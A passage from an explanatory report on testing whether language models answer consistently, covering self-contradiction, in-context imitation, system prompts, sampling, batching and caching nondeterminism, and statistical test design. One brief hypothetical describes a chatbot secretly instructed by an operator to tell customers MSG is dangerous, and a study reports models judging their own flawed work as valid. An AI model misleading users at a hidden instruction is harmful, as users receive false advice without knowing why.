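Asking all the questions together removed the contradictions for the two more capable models, but both gave fewer correct verdicts. The drop for gpt-5.4 is a single case, so this is weak evidence that the method reduces accuracy, but it is a good example of consistency improving without accuracy. This is probably because a model can work out later answers from its earlier ones. If it starts with the wrong deadline, it can then give a number of days and a verdict that match that deadline but are also wrong.

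Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, with more correct verdicts but a contradiction in every case. It got the subtraction wrong each time, even though its output included both dates. Zhyrko and colleagues exclude the model from their comparison because its two conditions also differed in other ways.

On the session view, the separate calls had six different speakers, so the conflict between their dates didn't count as inconsistency. A solicitor who asked the questions on different days would still be right to worry. The conflict might help, because the solicitor would see from it that something was wrong, but not from the six matching answers to a single request.

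A single reply can also contradict itself. In another experiment on the same cases, Zhyrko and colleagues asked for a verdict and the calculation behind it. The verdict conflicted with the calculation in six of 21 replies across three GPT models, including two of gpt-5.4's seven. In all six, the verdict called a late claim timely. The required format put the verdict before the arithmetic, which may have committed the models to an answer too early. Under every candidate in the earlier table, these replies would count as inconsistent if the candidate endorsed them, because both claims appear in the same reply.

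### Consistency by imitation

*CAPE* tested seven models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a personality questionnaire of 120 statements. In one condition the prompt contained only the current statement, and in the other it also contained all the model's earlier answers. The researchers ran the questionnaire three times for each kind of variation, such as a new order for the answer options, and counted how many statements got the same score in all three runs.

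Agreement usually rose when earlier answers were visible. GPT-4-Turbo's rose from 45% to 91% when the order of the options varied, and from 54% to 85% when the statements were paraphrased. But its agreement fell from 53% to 33% when the instructions varied, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 40% to 24% when the temperature varied. These models are old, so the effects may differ in size for newer ones.

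*CAPE* attributes the models' gain in consistency to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context. The gain does not show that the models were standing by what they had said. The score compared separate runs, and each run saw only its own earlier answers, so no run could have been trying to agree with another.

In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers falsified the history so that the model seemed to have given the neutral answer to every earlier statement. Normally the models chose this option two or three times in 120. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. Being neutral about whether one worries a lot is no reason to be neutral about poetry, so these models were copying a pattern rather than keeping to a position.

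The false history also shows that a model may not have written every reply attributed to it. Suppose a tester inserts "MSG is harmful" as an earlier reply and the model then says that MSG is safe. The two answers contradict each other, but the model wrote only the second. It would be right to disown the inserted reply, and a test that rewarded agreement with that reply would reward a mistake.

Showing a model its earlier answers also changed its personality scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. A model can therefore have two different steady profiles, depending on whether its earlier answers are shown. A tester who compares an answer from the middle of a long questionnaire with an answer to an isolated question may be measuring the difference between those profiles.

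### When an instruction excuses a change

The system prompt can change an answer even if the user's words stay the same. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, gave models competition mathematics problems under different prompts. Some described a strictly regulated deployment and others an unrestricted development environment. Some said the user was on a free plan and others that the user was paying. They counted a different final answer as inconsistent, but allowed the wording and reasoning to vary.

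To allow for chance, the researchers also repeated each problem under the original setting. If p is how often answers from the two settings differ, and p₀ is how often repeated answers under the original setting differ, then

excess = max(0, p − p₀)

score = average excess / (1 − average p₀)

Suppose a model answers 33 for free users 90% of the time and for paying users 50% of the time, and otherwise answers 35. Two answers for free users differ 18% of the time, and an answer for a free user differs from one for a paying user 50% of the time. The excess is 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. If every problem were like this one, the score would be 0.32/0.82, or about 0.39.

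The formula can miss a change. If the model answers 33 half the time for free users but always answers 33 for paying users, both p and p₀ are 50% and the excess is zero, although paying users get much steadier answers. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, scores ranged from 0.52 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.10 for the largest one tested. These figures also include a switch between open and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show the effect of the system prompt alone.

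The rule is fair for mathematics, because the user's payment plan doesn't affect the solution. It would be too strict if applied to every instruction from an operator, the business that deploys the model. An operator can tell a chatbot to be cheerful or brief, and "Yes, MSG is fine!" makes much the same claim as a sober paragraph. An operator can also limit the chatbot to restaurant bookings. If it then replies "I can only help with bookings", it makes no claim about MSG, so it doesn't contradict any other answer. But if it replies "There is no evidence on that", it makes a false factual claim, which the instruction to stay on topic doesn't justify.

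An assigned role can excuse more if the user knows about it. In a game set in the 1970s, a chatbot playing a food campaigner can say that MSG ruins people's health without itself claiming that this is true. If the player leaves the story and asks whether MSG is really harmful, the chatbot should give the same answer it would give outside the game. If the operator assigns the role secretly, the user will take the campaigner's claim as advice.

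An example from Shanahan and colleagues makes a similar point. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may say that France are the world champions. They describe the model as playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. That may explain the error well, but the user asked who the champions are now and didn't agree to talk to someone from 2018.

Suppose a company that sells MSG-free soup instructs its chatbot to tell customers that MSG is dangerous. The instruction explains why this chatbot disagrees with others built on the same model, but it gives no reason to think that MSG is dangerous. If the product is the speaker, its disagreement with another company's chatbot isn't an inconsistency, but customers still get a false answer. If the same chatbot tells the company's investors that MSG is safe, the product is also inconsistent.

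The system prompt can also contain real information, such as today's soup menu, and answers about the soups should change with it. A useful check for any instruction is whether users would understand the answer differently if they could read the system prompt. They would understand a cheerful answer the same way, but they would discount the soup company's warning, which suggests that the warning relied on their not knowing about the instruction.

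### Writing and judging

A model can also take on two roles in one piece of work, such as writing code and then reviewing it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* studies this in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. Each model first produces something that meets a condition, then judges in a second call whether the condition holds.

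In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers its own edited question. Guessing sometimes gives the expected answer, so the researchers corrected for chance:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

With five options, for example, chance is 20%, so 52% agreement becomes a corrected score of 0.40, which was the average on this test. The models scored higher when they judged examples of a concept that they had written themselves, with 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for deliberately invalid ones. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on invalid examples, which is worse than guessing.

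A tendency to agree could explain the lower scores on invalid examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from the consistency they want to measure. Some of the disagreement is also due to chance. When they repeated 200 tests five times each, about 92% of the results matched the most common result for that test.

When a model writes a deliberately invalid example, it implicitly claims that the example is invalid, without endorsing the example itself. A later verdict that the example is valid contradicts this claim. If each call has its own speaker, the conflict is only a disagreement between a writer and a reviewer. Developers would still have a problem, because a reviewer with a different idea of the concept may reject good work or pass bad work.

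High agreement isn't necessarily reassuring either. The study compared agreement scores with how often models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Among models with similar scores on a medical exam, those with higher agreement tended to repeat more of the mistakes (p = 0.036), though this correlation is based on only ten models. Within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept, so a user can't use a high agreement score to tell which answers to distrust.

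The association was much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasons and then judges its own answer. A model that accepts its own incomplete reasons may also fail to flag that its medical advice omits a warning to seek urgent care. If so, asking the same model to check the advice would add little protection, even if it applied its standards consistently.

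## Model versions, random sampling and serving hardware

Two users can send a chatbot identical text, with the same system prompt and nothing else in the session, and still get different answers, usually because the program samples tokens at random. Testers often switch sampling off to prevent this, but the answers can still differ because of how the server does its arithmetic, or because the company has replaced the model between requests.

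### Drawing a token

Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose a model is asked whether MSG is safe and has only two candidate tokens, "Yes" with a logit of 2 and "No" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 0.73, and two independent replies differ 39% of the time. At 0.2, the probability of "Yes" is 0.993, and replies differ about 1% of the time. As T approaches zero, the probability of "Yes" approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature zero". The logits are the same throughout, so the rate of disagreement depends on the temperature setting as well as on the model.

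To make the draw, the program generates a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "Yes" if the number is below 0.73. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random. If the generator starts from the same seed, it produces the same numbers in the same order. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a sampled reply is repeatable if the seed, weights, context, decoding settings and numerical environment are all the same.

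The seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. If the number drawn is 0.725 and the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.731 to 0.720, the same seed produces "No". Web pages can also change and database queries can time out, so a chatbot that looks things up may have a different context on the second run even with the same seed.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee a repeat

One reason is that the temperature setting may have no effect. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), says that setting a temperature causes no error but has no effect. The paper's author sent that model one prompt twice at "zero" and got the same final answer with different reasoning. A tester can therefore believe that sampling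 is off when it isn't.

Even real greedy decoding may not repeat, because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and rounds after every addition:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

Processors keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits of the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues, gives the example of eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, all close to zero.

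Each logit depends on a huge number of such additions. A tiny error rarely changes which token has the highest score, but it can when two are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". The model assigns "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight change in rounding reverses their order, and the rest of the recipe may then differ too.

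### Requests that share a server

Rounding makes the order of addition matter, but it doesn't explain why that order would change between two runs on one machine. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), gave results identical to the last bit. It also reports that the computation that produces a language model's logits normally contains no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. It therefore rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the order changes because a GPU adds up the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish.

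The article instead identifies batching as the cause. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides the arithmetic to suit the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute complete sums for its share of the requests. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between cores and then add the partial totals. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

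A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the batch size. Standard serving software lacks this property, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is, even though nothing from other people's conversations enters the user's own. The server can still be fully deterministic, always producing the same answers for the same set of simultaneous requests, but no single user controls which requests arrive together.

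*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that in the lab's own test a large open model produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero, and 1,000 identical ones once the calculations were batch-invariant. Deterministic serving reduces throughput by roughly a third, and commercial services don't currently guarantee it. *GYROval* also quotes Anthropic's documentation, which says that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

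### Which tokens are at risk

Most tokens are at little risk of changing when a model is run again on the same question. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, batching each test question with other, randomly chosen questions. They repeated this 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, stopping as soon as any run's text diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as five points. The large variations were almost all in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

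The logits themselves varied about equally everywhere, so the pattern comes from softmax. With two candidates and a temperature of 1,

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

If rounding widens the gap between the logits by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.525, but a probability of 0.990 rises only to 0.991. Larger batches increased the variation, but the model and GPU type made little difference. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could estimate the risk from the token probabilities of a single run.

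That estimate would have to depend on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, a token whose probability varies between 0.65 and 0.70 is chosen every time, so small variations change the output only when the top tokens are nearly tied. Under sampling with the same seed, a shift in a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.525 changes the chosen token in at most one draw in 40. Two runs with different seeds would differ far more often than that.

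### Cached prefixes and quantised weights

An answer can change even if nobody else is using the server. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation. To save time, servers use prefix caching, storing the vectors they computed for this text and reusing them. When it reuses them, the server processes fewer tokens at once, which probably changes the order in which it adds numbers, just as a different batch size does.

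*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. It uses 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. With caching off, repeated runs matched down to the probability of every token in all ten combinations of model, weight format and serving program, but many runs diverged when caching was on.

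The share of tasks in which turning the cache on changed at least one token depended on quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. The table shows this share for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, averaged over ten random orders of the tasks.

| Bits per weight (nominal) | Tasks that changed |
|---|---|
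| 16 | 37.4% |
| 8 | 59.5% |
| 4 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 77.1% |

Quantisation could have this effect by creating more near-ties or by increasing the numerical disturbance. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common at three bits as at 16, but the disturbance was 4.9 times as large. When the researchers ran the four-bit weights through 16-bit arithmetic, the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%. The special arithmetic for quantised weights was therefore mainly responsible, rather than the rounding of the weights.

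llama.cpp also keeps a second cache, of whole conversations, which is on by default. Repeating the 80 tasks changed 31 of them with this cache on and one with it off. When the researchers restored the caches to the same state before each run, every run repeated exactly. The output therefore depended on which requests the server had handled earlier, something that appears nowhere in the prompt.

A different token often doesn't change the answer. On 500 school mathematics problems at four bits, the text of the cached and uncached replies differed for 45.4%. Only 12 answers changed between right and wrong, with nine becoming right and three becoming wrong, which is not a detectable change in accuracy. These small models solved too few of the tool-using tasks to show whether agents are equally robust.

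Answers to harder problems can be more sensitive to batch size. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open models puzzles in which speakers make claims about whether one another's statements are true. Each main puzzle has exactly one solution, but the models often declared it contradictory. Bae had used greedy decoding in batches of 16 or 32. When he regenerated 64 of the replies one at a time, only 41 gave the same verdict, and in a larger check 175 of 256 did. Long written reasoning probably contributed, since an early change can affect many later steps.

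Bae's main finding held in the larger check, where removing the circular references from a puzzle reduced false reports of contradiction by 30.5 percentage points with single requests and by 27.3 with batches. But averages aren't always this steady. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that an evaluation's conclusions could change depending only on which repeat it used.

### Asking the same question ten times

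Small models often change their answers when sampling is on. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models four-option questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as steady if the model gave the same letter at least nine times. A model that picks one letter 90% of the time on each question would pass on about 74% of questions.

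| Model | Steady at 0.3 | Steady at 0.7 | Steady at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Average accuracy changes little even when a higher temperature makes answers less consistent. For the smaller model, it fell from 64.5% at the lowest temperature to 61.6% at the highest. Accuracy on the questions that model answered the same way nine times in ten rose from 73% to 86%, because only answers with a very high probability stay that consistent at a high temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues report in their preprint, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), that most runs stopped after three tokens, so the models answered without reasoning first. They add that larger models may have seen the questions in training.

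The kind of question matters too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times at a temperature of 0.2. The answers to mathematics questions were stable, but more than half of the questions about which emoji went with a tweet got different answers. They describe this as instability on subjective matters and as a reason to study models' values. But several emojis suit most tweets, and the model cannot determine which one the writer chose, so the result may show little more than variation in guesses.

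In *Unstable Intelligence*, a study led from Washington State University, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 business journal articles. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, repeating the identical prompt ten times, and marked an answer correct if it matched the article's finding.

| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
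| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| At least one change of answer | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues call the consistency poor and point out that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer. That figure includes hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong every time, and those answers are perfectly consistent. A news report by Petrova (2026), *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, wrongly gives the share of identical answers in 2025 as 73% instead of 87%. In Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, Cicek does mention several hypotheses that got five "true" and five "false" answers.

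The paper doesn't report the temperature or whether each repeat began a new session, so it is hard to tell how much of the 13% came from random sampling. Its more worrying result is that ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses in 2025, because it tended to call every hypothesis true.

### When the model itself changes

A company can replace a model without changing its name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that it had become far worse at recognizing prime numbers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly answered "not prime", so the update had apparently changed the model's default guess more than its ability to recognize primes.

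Developers can now often pin a model, which means requesting a fixed version of it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, pinned the version where the provider allowed it. It also ran the compared methods on the same day and repeated the experiment with open weights, which no provider can change. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "fingerprint" code that helps users notice changes to its system, but promises only that results will be mostly consistent. Pinning fixes the weights, but batching and low-level software can still vary.

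Recording a model's name is not always enough to explain why its answers changed. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) logged the model names requested and returned for 200 calls per model within three minutes on 1 September 2026. For one model, both names were "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't identify a version. The log also lists the services' default sampling settings as unknown. A later tester who sent the same requests and got different numbers could not tell whether the model, the settings or chance was responsible.

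If an update changes a chatbot's answer on MSG from "harmful" to "safe", the product's two answers contradict each other, but the change may be a correction. We wouldn't want a company to preserve a mistake for the sake of consistency, though users could reasonably expect a note that the earlier answer was wrong. If the update is unannounced, users can't tell a correction from random variation.

### What a random flip shows

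Suppose a user asks whether a hypothesis is true, gets a yes, regenerates the reply and gets a no. The two answers can't both be right, but it is less clear that the system is inconsistent, because it may not believe either one. *Wrong and More Confident* takes such a flip to mean that the model has not committed to a single answer. This seems right for a hypothesis that gets five "true" and five "false" answers. The system is then more like a person guessing than one who holds two opposite beliefs, and its fault is presenting each guess as a plain statement. "I'm not sure, but probably true" would have been a better reply both times.

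The share of replies that flip is still a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. In the MSG example, the same logits produce "No" 27% of the time at one temperature and less than 1% at another. In a longer reply, the verdict may depend on a random choice between two synonyms many tokens earlier. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, as ChatGPT did for one hypothesis in seven.

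Some flips show neither a contradiction nor uncertainty about a fact. Somebody who asks twice for lottery numbers, for example, should get different ones.

### The dispute over determinism

Thinking Machines Lab treats unrepeatable answers as a defect that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a language model is a probability distribution over answers and that forcing it to give only one hides what a tester most needs to know. They distinguish bitwise determinism (every run is identical) from distributional reproducibility (the frequencies of the answers stay the same) and semantic stability (the meaning stays the same), and they would prioritize the last two.

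Greedy decoding can hide differences that repeated sampling would reveal. If one model gives "safe" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, both will answer "safe" under greedy decoding. A dangerous reply with a probability of 1% may never appear under greedy decoding, whereas 200 samples have an 87% chance of containing it at least once. *GYROval* cites a related warning from the researcher Miller that lowering the temperature can bias an evaluation. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every true-or-false question, its accuracy is 60% with sampling at a temperature of 1 and 100% with greedy decoding.

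But these objections apply to greedy decoding, which batch-invariant arithmetic doesn't require. A tester can leave sampling on, use a different seed for each of 200 replies, and then both see the spread of answers and reproduce any one of them. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether repeatability should be the default, given that it slows the server down. On a service that doesn't offer repeatability, a tester can still estimate how often each answer occurs by asking many times, provided the model and its settings stay the same during the test.

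## How to design a fair test of consistency

A tester who sends a chatbot exactly the same input twice can learn only how much its answers vary by chance. If the tester instead compares answers from two real conversations, the users may have asked slightly different things, given different information or needed the answer for different purposes. Any of these could justify a different reply, so the tester may count good answers as faults.

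A fair test changes one variable at a time. The tester names the variable, explains why it shouldn't affect the answer, and changes it while fixing or randomising the others, as Trhlik and colleagues did with the deployment context.

The explanation has to suit the particular question and should cover what ought to stay the same. For example, a child and an adult should get the same facts in different words.

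Before they see any answers, testers should write down which contextual variables must stay fixed, because almost any difference between two prompts can seem relevant to someone who already knows the result. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of language models as graders, includes a dated list of changes to its plan and marks the one made after the evaluation had started.

### Fixing, randomising and recording

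If a tester fixes a variable, the result may hold only for the chosen value. Suppose a question always lists "safe" before "harmful", and the model tends to pick whichever option comes first. Its answers will look consistent across wordings only because the order never changes. Using both orders equally often with each wording averages this effect out.

Averaging across both orders can hide the effect of a rewording that matters only when "harmful" comes first. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) therefore paired every wording with both orders, so that they could separately estimate the effects of the wording, the order and the combination of the two.

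Testers using a commercial service can't control how busy the server is, and sometimes can't choose the model version. They can alternate requests between the two settings of the variable they are testing, so that an unannounced update affects both about equally. If they sent all the requests for one setting on Monday and all those for the other on Friday, any change caused by an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of that variable.

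| Variable | When testing something else | When testing this variable |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Randomise over several paraphrases, with the same ones in both settings | Vary it if people agree that the wordings ask the same thing |
| Time | Fix the date the question is about, and record when each request went out | Vary it for claims that don't change with time |
| Addressee | Fix | Vary it if the answer doesn't depend on the person asking |
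| Evidence | Fix, word for word | Vary it to check that the answer changes by the right amount, or add irrelevant text |
| User's opinion | Leave it out | Vary it without giving reasons, on matters where users know no more than the model |
| Task | Fix, and record it even if the prompt states none | Vary it for factual questions, or ask for a judgement apart from the task |
| Persona | Fix | Vary the tone or character, but ask the question outside any story |
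| System prompt | Fix, and record the full text | Vary it if reading it wouldn't change how users understand the answer |
| Session history | Start a new session for every reply | Vary unrelated earlier messages, without inventing replies for the model |
| Version | Fix if possible, otherwise alternate the settings and record the dates | Vary it to measure an update, which may turn out to be a correction |
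| Sampling | Fix the temperature at the value users get, and randomise the seed | Vary the temperature to see how much of the variation depends on it |
| Serving | Record what the provider discloses, and alternate the settings | Vary it on a server the tester controls |

### An edit changes more than one thing

To change a variable, a tester usually has to change some words, and models can react to the new wording itself. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam questions about medical cases. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, but it did so almost as often (14.1%) when they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, so the first figure alone doesn't show a strong reaction to gender.

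Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this. Yang and colleagues also reanalysed a set of medical triage questions with two Llama models. Of 24 effects of gender or writing style, 14 were larger than the variation between repeats of the same prompt, but 12 of those were not reliably larger than the effect of paraphrasing the prompt.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients should visit a clinic, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered about 5% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered about 13%. A tester who compared a one-word edit with a complete rewrite could easily miss a real effect of the edit.

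To check that their method could detect a strong effect, the team swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?". The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time. Adding a year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect that answer, had almost no effect. Other consistency tests could also include one edit that must change the answer and one that must not. If the first has no effect, something is probably wrong with the prompts or the scoring.

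A paraphrase baseline shows whether gender matters more than an ordinary rewording, but it doesn't show that the 14.9% is acceptable. If neither gender nor wording is a reason for a different diagnosis, the model is unstable with respect to both, and a wrong diagnosis is just as serious if a synonym could also have caused it. The baseline may also be too high, because some paraphrases of a medical case subtly change its meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method measures sensitivity without showing whether it is appropriate.

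### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in two settings. The probability of "yes" is p = 0.7 in the first and q = 0.4 in the second. If a tester draws one answer from each, they disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

But answers also disagree within a setting. Two answers from the first setting disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) = 0.42, and two from the second with probability 2q(1 − q) = 0.48. The average is 0.45, so the change of setting adds only 0.09. In general,

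[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

With more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities.

The baseline has to include disagreement among repeats from both settings. The study of free and paying users subtracted only the disagreement among repeats from the original setting, so it would miss a change that raised an answer's probability from 0.5 to 1. Repeats for paying users never disagree in that case, so averaging the two settings lowers the baseline from 50% to 25%. This raises the excess disagreement from zero to 25 percentage points, which equals the squared change in probability, (0.5 − 1)².

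Squaring also makes modest changes look tiny. If the probability of "yes" shifts by ten percentage points, the excess is only one point. Testers should also report p − q, which shows the size and direction of the change.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applies this kind of correction to judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. Each judge graded each of 880 items four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. One judge became so erratic inside agent software that its repeated answers to the same wording hardly agreed more often than its answers to different wordings. As a result, it seemed less sensitive to wording there than when the researchers called it directly. The researchers therefore don't interpret a corrected score if repeated answers to the same wording agree less than 90% of the time.

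Switching sampling off makes a model's answers more repeatable, but it can also amplify the effect of wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeats fell from 35% to 0.6%. Agreement across wordings rose from 57% to 71%, even though the part of the disagreement caused by wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. This can happen because a model may lean slightly towards "yes" under one wording and slightly towards "no" under another, and at temperature 0 it gives those answers nearly every time.

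*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar pattern in biology. Models received two similar prompts for selecting the top 20 genes from the same table. Some models gave almost the same list each time they received the same prompt, but their lists for the two prompts had little in common. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may have been appropriate.

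### How many repeats are enough

In practice a tester doesn't know p and q and has to estimate them from n replies in each setting. The standard error of the estimated difference is

SE = √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

With 20 replies per setting, the standard error is √(0.45/20) = 0.15. The true difference of 0.3 is two standard errors, so a test with the usual 5% threshold would miss it about half the time. With 100 replies per setting, the standard error is 0.067 and the difference is 4.5 standard errors.

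The squared difference has a further problem, which is that it comes out too high on average. Random errors in either direction add to a square:

average of (p̂ − q̂)² = (p − q)² + SE²

Here p̂ and q̂ are the shares of "yes" among the replies. In the example, the true value is 0.09, but the average estimate is 0.1125 with 20 replies per setting and 0.0945 with 100. The error is more misleading when p and q are equal. If both are 0.5 and the tester collects five replies in each setting, the average estimate is 0.10, or ten points of excess disagreement, when the true value is zero.

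*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which compares how models respond to different kinds of threats, derives an estimate without this bias. For yes-or-no answers it is

(p̂ − q̂)² − [p̂(1 − p̂) + q̂(1 − q̂)] / (n − 1)

If 14 of 20 replies are "yes" in one setting and 8 of 20 in the other, the corrected estimate is 0.09 − 0.45/19, or about 0.066. A tester can get the same number by counting disagreements, as long as the count never compares a reply with itself. The estimate for a single question can be negative, and negative values should stay in the average over questions because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

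Feng and colleagues checked the correction by giving a judge several identical prompts and treating them as different wordings. With two replies per prompt and order, the estimated wording effect was 0.041 before correction and −0.005 after. The correction also reversed a comparison between two judges on 50 items. Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 before correction (0.025 against 0.019) and less sensitive after (0.005 against 0.018). The result is less certain for other items, because the interval that accounts for the choice of items just includes zero.

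Repeating each question more times can't make up for having too few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from drawing another answer to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More repeats reduce only prediction noise. Asking the same questions in both settings often reduces data noise, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel.

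Repeating every question many times can be expensive, so a tester may estimate the noise floor from a sample. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reruns 200 of its test prompts once with a new seed. It uses a separate estimate for a different type of prompt, which is sensible because a noise floor measured on arithmetic questions would probably be too low for moral dilemmas.

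A conclusion about language models in general also requires testing models from several companies. Models from one company share training data and methods, so they may share a weakness too. When Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, two of their four claims no longer held.

### Deciding whether two answers match

A program can compare letters or numbers exactly, but exact comparison fails for sentences because different wordings can mean the same thing. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same in context but share no words.

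In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) kept the pairwise formula of Elazar and colleagues but replaced the exact match with programs that compare meanings. Three people labelled 903 pairs of answers as equivalent or not, and largely agreed with one another. Scores from a program that checks whether one answer follows from another correlated with these labels at 0.70, compared with 0.32 for word overlap and only −0.28 for a program that looks for contradictions.

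The people were judging sameness of meaning, so that last figure doesn't show that the program detects contradictions poorly. "MSG is safe" and "MSG is safe, and it adds flavour" differ in meaning without contradicting each other. A tester looking for contradictions needs labels that show whether answers contradict each other.

A single score for long answers can also hide a conflict. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 270 prompts and measured how far the answers supported one another. It rated GPT 5.5 consistent on 97.0% of the prompts and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. Yet two highly rated answers from Claude 4.7 conflicted about HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. One said it guarantees both encryption and the site's domain, while the other said it guarantees only encryption. Such answers may agree in nearly every other sentence,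 so it would be better to list the claims in each answer and compare them one by one.

Automatic comparison can also raise false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran about 561,000 checks, such as whether the answer stayed the same after a paraphrase, and 18% failed on average. When the researchers inspected failures by hand, they found many false alarms. Some occurred because the edit had changed the question, and others because the similarity program had compared the answers incorrectly. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article about the same experiment, notes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the standard for passing.

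### Checking the judge

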